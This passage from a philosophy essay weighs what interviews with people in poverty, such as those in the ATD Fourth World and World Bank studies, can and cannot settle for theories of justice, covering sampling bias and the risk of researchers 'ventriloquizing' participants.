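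The later ATD Fourth World study supports some of their additions. Participants described the guilt of being unable to give to others, which fits the category of doing good. One American activist said the welfare system can make you feel as though you "have to steal your way out of poverty", which others might describe as being unable to live within the law. Nussbaum's list had neither item. The ATD participants were mostly in different countries from the earlier interviewees and answered different questions, so their agreement is better evidence than interviewing the same people again would be.

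### What testimony can't settle

A critic might say that this research shows what people believe, not what is right. Cabrera raises a version of this problem for Deveaux, who draws her moral conclusions from movements of poor people. Deveaux leaves out the RSS because she considers it xenophobic. The RSS is a Hindu nationalist organization in India that runs schools and welfare programs and has millions of members, many of them poor. Cabrera agrees there are good grounds for leaving it out, but points out that Deveaux must have had a principle of equality before she chose whom to learn from.

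This seems right, and grounded theorists can accept it. They can't get a whole moral theory from interviews, but philosophers can't get one from their intuitions either without already trusting some of them. Interviews are most useful for correcting facts and finding cases that a principle doesn't cover. A philosopher who believes that justice requires giving everyone an adequate income can learn from the pupils with torn shorts that a school also has to avoid shaming them, without giving up her principle or deferring to anyone.

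The samples are a more serious difficulty. The World Bank's researchers chose countries partly by whether people there were willing and able to carry out the study. ATD Fourth World worked where it or a partner organization was already active, so it was less likely to reach people who avoid organizations. In France it couldn't pay participants, because payment might have cost them their benefits, and this may have kept away some of those with the least time to spare. A larger sample wouldn't remove these biases. Finding out who is missing and why can help. Brooke Ackerly interviewed everyone who had left a meeting of activists early and found that they were all young women who couldn't get their concerns onto the agenda.

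Researchers and philosophers still write most of the conclusions. Four members of the research teams wrote the World Bank's book, and two professors wrote *Disadvantage*. Ackerly and colleagues list mistakes authors can make, such as choosing interviewees who already agree with them, or "ventriloquism", which means interpreting people's words to say what the author wanted to say. They advise theorists to record each decision about whom to include and how to interpret the answers, so critics can see where bias might have entered.

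A professor can write on behalf of disadvantaged people, much as a lawyer can draft a contract for a client who has never read one, as long as the client can have it explained and refuse to sign. ATD Fourth World's national teams, which included people in poverty, could object to the list of nine dimensions before it was published, but the people the World Bank consulted had no comparable chance. Ackerly and colleagues say that theorists owe participants an account of the findings that they can understand and use. If a philosopher interviews cleaners about fair wages and publishes the results only in a journal that charges for access, she hasn't given the cleaners a way to correct her.
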